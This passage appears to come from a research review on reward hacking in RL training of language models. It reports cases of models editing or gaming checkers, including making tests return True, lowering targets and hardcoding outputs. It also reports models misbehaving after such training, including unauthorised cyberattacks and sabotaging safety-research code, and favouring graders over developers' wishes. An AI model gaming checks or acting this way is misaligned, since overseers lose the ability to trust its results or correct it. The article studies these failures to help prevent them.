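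Experiments with judges support the contrast. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which the judge tended to approve stock opening phrases. By the end, 94% of the policy's outputs were "Thought Process:".

Judges also miss more mistakes when a stronger model makes them. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 language models judged one another's answers without an answer key, and one judge caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. J can't exceed the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects, so for the strong model it was at most 0.17. Weak models tend to contradict themselves, whereas strong models often carry an early mistake through a consistent argument. When strong models wrote the answers, using GPT-4o as the judge improved the results hardly more than using a 7-billion-parameter model did.

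These figures compare two different models, so they are only indirect evidence of what happens as one policy improves during training. They also don't apply to a program that checks answers against a key. If the key is 77, the program rejects 78 however convincing the working is.

Srivastava and Aggarwal qualify their claim in the next paragraph, warning that a policy will exploit any gaps in a test suite. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how often the other premises hold.

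### When the policy can edit the checker

Automatic checking stops a policy from earning reward through persuasion, but a policy that can edit the checking program can still cheat. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a small environment. The policy has to combine numbers to reach a target, for example 3, 5 and 7 to make 26 (3 × 7 + 5). It receives one file with the problem and another with the test, and it can change both. It could, for example, lower the target to 15 and answer 3 + 5 + 7. The training reward depends on whether the test passes. A hidden check uses the original problem, so the researchers can count every hack.

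Of eight models trained with the hackable reward, six improved at the arithmetic without learning to hack, so a loophole doesn't always lead to hacking. The other two learned to exploit the loophole. One, Qwen2.5-3B, changed the target to match an expression it could compute.

The results were different when the six models were first trained to imitate a stronger one, a common way to prepare a policy for reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 solutions, and the researchers kept the 15,599 that passed the test, about 1.2% of which had passed by cheating. By Gupta and Joshi's count, two of the six models then began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, ended up hacking in 96% of its attempts, almost always by making the test return "True". Llama-3.1-8B was trained on the same examples but hardly hacked.

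Keeping only solutions that pass the test can't remove these examples, because they passed by cheating. When Khalifa and colleagues filtered the solutions with the hidden check instead, Qwen2.5-7B's hacking stayed near zero and it solved about 78% of the problems. They also recommend making the test file read-only, which would restore the first premise in this environment.

A learned reward can also help. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) added a reward learned from human demonstrations to the hackable test. The resulting policy solved nearly as many problems as one trained on the hidden check and hacked very little, even though 10% of the demonstrations contained hacks. According to the paper, this won't always prevent hacking. Still, the result complicates the argument for automatic checks, because here adding a learned reward made the automatic one safer.

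### When the check tests less than the specification

A checker can be deterministic, free of bugs and out of the policy's reach, and still accept attempts that don't meet the specification. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) found this with logic puzzles about trains. The model reads a description of several trains, each labelled as going east or west, and must write a general rule that explains the difference, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car".

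Because many different rules can be correct, the checker applies the model's rule to the trains and tests whether the directions come out right, rather than comparing the answer with a key. The answer "train 0 goes east, train 3 goes east" also passes this test, although it contains no rule.

To detect such answers, Helff and colleagues apply each model answer to a copy of the puzzle in which every train and car has a new name. The rule about red cars still works, but a list of the old names doesn't. The table gives the number of puzzles on which a model's answer passed the original check but failed after the renaming.

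| Model | 500 easier puzzles | 500 harder puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, low reasoning effort | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 0 | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 1 | 82 |
| GPT-5 nano | 37 | 331 |
| Olmo-3 32B | 0 | 0 |
| Olmo-3.1 32B (longer reinforcement learning) | 3 | 10 |

Helff and colleagues classify eight models, including GPT-4o, as trained without verifiable rewards, and none of them used the shortcut. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI doesn't publish its training methods, so the researchers had to presume them, and because GPT-5 nano accounts for almost three quarters of all the shortcuts.

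A training experiment gives clearer evidence of the cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, one with the original check and one with the renaming check. In the run with the original check, the rewards from the two checks rose together until about step 250. The original reward then kept rising while the renaming reward levelled off, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale. In the run with the renaming check, the gap stayed near zero.

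The renaming check is still weaker than the specification. A model could describe every eastbound train by its full list of features and join the descriptions with "or". That answer would pass the check without identifying a pattern. Testing the rule on new trains would catch most such answers.

A designer can look for such gaps before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) tests reward checkers with fuzzing, which automatically generates many inputs to find ones the checker handles wrongly. Fuzzing can find faults in a checker but can't prove that none remain.

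### Whether any fixed check can capture the intent

Even a check that enforces the whole specification rewards the wrong thing if the specification is wrong, as with the Lean exercises that leave out a necessary condition. *The Verification Horizon* argues that this problem is permanent for coding agents. People often can't say everything they want until they see a result that lacks something, and a stronger policy finds more of the differences between the specification and what people intended. The Qwen Team therefore claims that no fixed reward function stays effective as the policy improves. Eventually the policy either exploits the reward or passes so consistently that it no longer learns from the reward.

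The team judges a check by three qualities. *Scalability* means that the check takes little enough time and compute for training. *Faithfulness* is how much of the user's intent it reflects. *Robustness* is how well its verdicts hold up when a policy optimises against them. In the team's assessment, each common method lacks one of the three:

| Method | Scalable | Faithful | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
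| Unit tests | Yes | Only to a small part of the intent | Fairly |
| Language model as judge | Yes | Yes | No |
| Human expert | No | Yes | Yes |

The team's answer is to keep changing the checks as the policy improves, as it did with its monitor for shortcuts.

It also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program behaves as specified. But a checker can still avoid ever accepting a wrong program, for example by rejecting every program that comes without a valid proof of correctness. It would reject many correct programs, but a policy couldn't exploit those rejections.

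The strongest objection to the Qwen Team's claim is that it is too broad. If the answer key is right and the comparison is exact, every answer that passes is correct, so a stronger policy has nothing to exploit. Khalifa and colleagues make a similar point about mathematics, where matching the answer is almost the same as achieving the goal. If the policy gets every question right, the designer needs harder questions rather than a new checker. There is also little evidence that checkers with answer keys or tests get worse as a policy improves. Gupta and Joshi call this a hypothesis. In the experiment with leaky Python tests, the share of wrong programs among those rewarded didn't appear to grow over 800 steps.

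However, a period without hacking is weak evidence that a check will keep working. The check in the train puzzles seemed adequate for 250 steps, and Olmo's shortcuts appeared only after longer training. More capable models don't always hack more, since GPT-5 used far fewer shortcuts than GPT-5 nano. The Qwen Team's claim is most convincing for open-ended work such as building an application, where nobody can fully specify what is wanted, and much less convincing for arithmetic.

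Updating the checks is difficult too. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested whether language models could recognise hacks in 517 artificial coding sessions, about half of which contained one. The best model available in January 2026 scored 45% on detection when it saw one session at a time and 63% when it could compare several. Newer models may do better, but the policies they monitor are also improving. Anthropic says in its assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

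### When a simulation is closer to the intent

An exact check can be less faithful than a simulation if it measures the wrong thing. In the earlier example, a bracket may bend by at most 2 mm, and the simulator underestimates all bending by 5%. Instead of simulating the load, a designer could require the bracket to be at least 4 mm thick, which a program can check without error.

Suppose a bracket 4 mm thick bends by 1 mm under a load at its tip. For the same load, the bending is proportional to the cube of the bracket's length and inversely proportional to the cube of its thickness.

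| Bracket | Real bending | Thickness rule | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 mm thick, normal length | 1.00 mm | Pass | Pass |
| 3.5 mm thick, normal length | 1.49 mm | Fail (wrong) | Pass |
| 4 mm thick, 1.5 times as long | 3.38 mm | Pass (wrong) | Fail |
| 3.15 mm thick, normal length | 2.05 mm | Fail | Pass (wrong) |

The thickness rule is wrong about two of the four brackets, and a policy could exploit it by making brackets longer and longer. The simulation is wrong about only one, and that bracket misses the limit by 0.05 mm.

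This advantage lasts only while the error stays at 5%. The designer can therefore use exact rules to keep the dimensions within the range engineers have tested, and use the simulation to find which brackets in that range are strong enough. Neither check covers rust or manufacturing cost unless the designer adds them.

The Qwen Team made a similar change for web pages. A judge that only reads a page's code can favour longer code even when the page doesn't work. The team's interactive judge instead opens the page in a browser and simulates a user's actions. *The Verification Horizon* reports that this judge resists attempts to raise the score by lengthening the code, since it grades what the page does. It is still a language model, so a policy might find other ways to mislead it.

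### What carries over to other tasks

Training on checked tasks can improve a model on other tasks, as when training on simulated mechanics questions raised scores on maths problems. But hacking can carry over too. Khalifa and colleagues tested their trained models on ordinary programming problems, with up to three tests visible and the rest hidden. Among the solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that a monitoring model classified as hacks rose from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B. On these problems, the models mostly copied expected outputs into their code instead of rewriting the test, so they had learned something more general than a single trick.

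In November 2025, Anthropic reported that models that learned to hack its production coding environments also went on to misbehave in unrelated evaluations, according to the summary by Golechha, Black and Bloom in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Khalifa and colleagues say this included cooperating with malicious users and sabotaging code for safety research.

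Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, reproduced the result only in part. They trained four open models on programming problems with three deliberate loopholes. When the prompt described the loopholes but told the models not to use them, all four learned to hack in most settings. Misbehaviour outside the programming problems was much less consistent. One of the worst models misbehaved in 65% of cases on one evaluation but in less than 6% on three others. A comparison model trained without the loopholes also misbehaved slightly more, so hacking may not explain the whole increase.

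Anthropic later tried the experiment on a larger scale. In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large model on 80 production environments that they chose because they were hackable. In simulations, the model then carried out unauthorised cyberattacks to get a better score, which it never did before this training. It appeared well behaved when there was no clear grader, so ordinary evaluations could easily have missed the problem. The result shows what could happen if a developer made little effort to prevent hacking.

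All these models trained on faulty rewards, so better checks might have prevented the problem. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, argue that even a perfect grader might not be enough. A policy could learn to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. Under a perfect grader, this looks the same as doing what the designer wants, but the policy's behaviour can differ from what the designer wants when nobody is grading.

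To measure this tendency, they train two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In the first set, graders reward a certain coding style and the company's leadership prefers the opposite style. The second set reverses the two preferences. The researchers then compare how often each copy uses the style. If the first copy uses it in 80% of programs and the second in 30%, the measured tendency to follow the grader over the leadership is 50 percentage points.

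Højmark and colleagues applied the method to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. Later versions tended to side with the grader more. In two tests of honesty, the last version's behaviour also depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. So the fourth premise can fail even if the first three hold, although these experiments don't show how often it would after training with a perfect grader.

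### Why a rising score does not prove a faithful reward

Benchmark results can improve even when rewards are random, though designers often take better results as evidence that a reward works. Random rewards with a J of 0 raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by almost three quarters as much as correct rewards did. Gupta and Joshi describe three competing explanations for this gain.

The first is that GRPO's limit on each update favours what the model already tends to do. If the limit is 20% of a token's probability, a token with a probability of 90% can't fall below 72%, but its upper limit would be 108%, so the limit never stops it from rising. Random rewards can therefore make common tokens more common on average. Qwen often reasons in a style that resembles code, and strengthening this habit could improve its maths.

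A second group of researchers suspects that the model's training data included the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark that Qwen couldn't have memorised, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

The third explanation is that strong models of any family can improve under random rewards. Its proponents calculated that the effect of the update limit is too small to provide a learning signal, and found gains in models other than Qwen. In the original study, however, Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

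Gupta and Joshi consider the question open, because the studies used different prompts, models and update limits. More than one explanation could be right. In all three explanations, most of the gain comes from something the model already had, such as a useful habit, a memorised problem or general ability. The benchmark score rises even though the reward contains no information about which answers are right.

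A designer can test for this by training another copy of the model with random rewards. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, correct rewards added only 7.7 points more than random ones did. Gupta and Joshi also recommend using benchmarks newer than the model and testing more than one model family.

A rising training reward is even weaker evidence, because it comes from the check whose accuracy is in question. In the train puzzles, the reward kept rising after the model had stopped getting better at finding rules, and only the second, stricter check revealed this.
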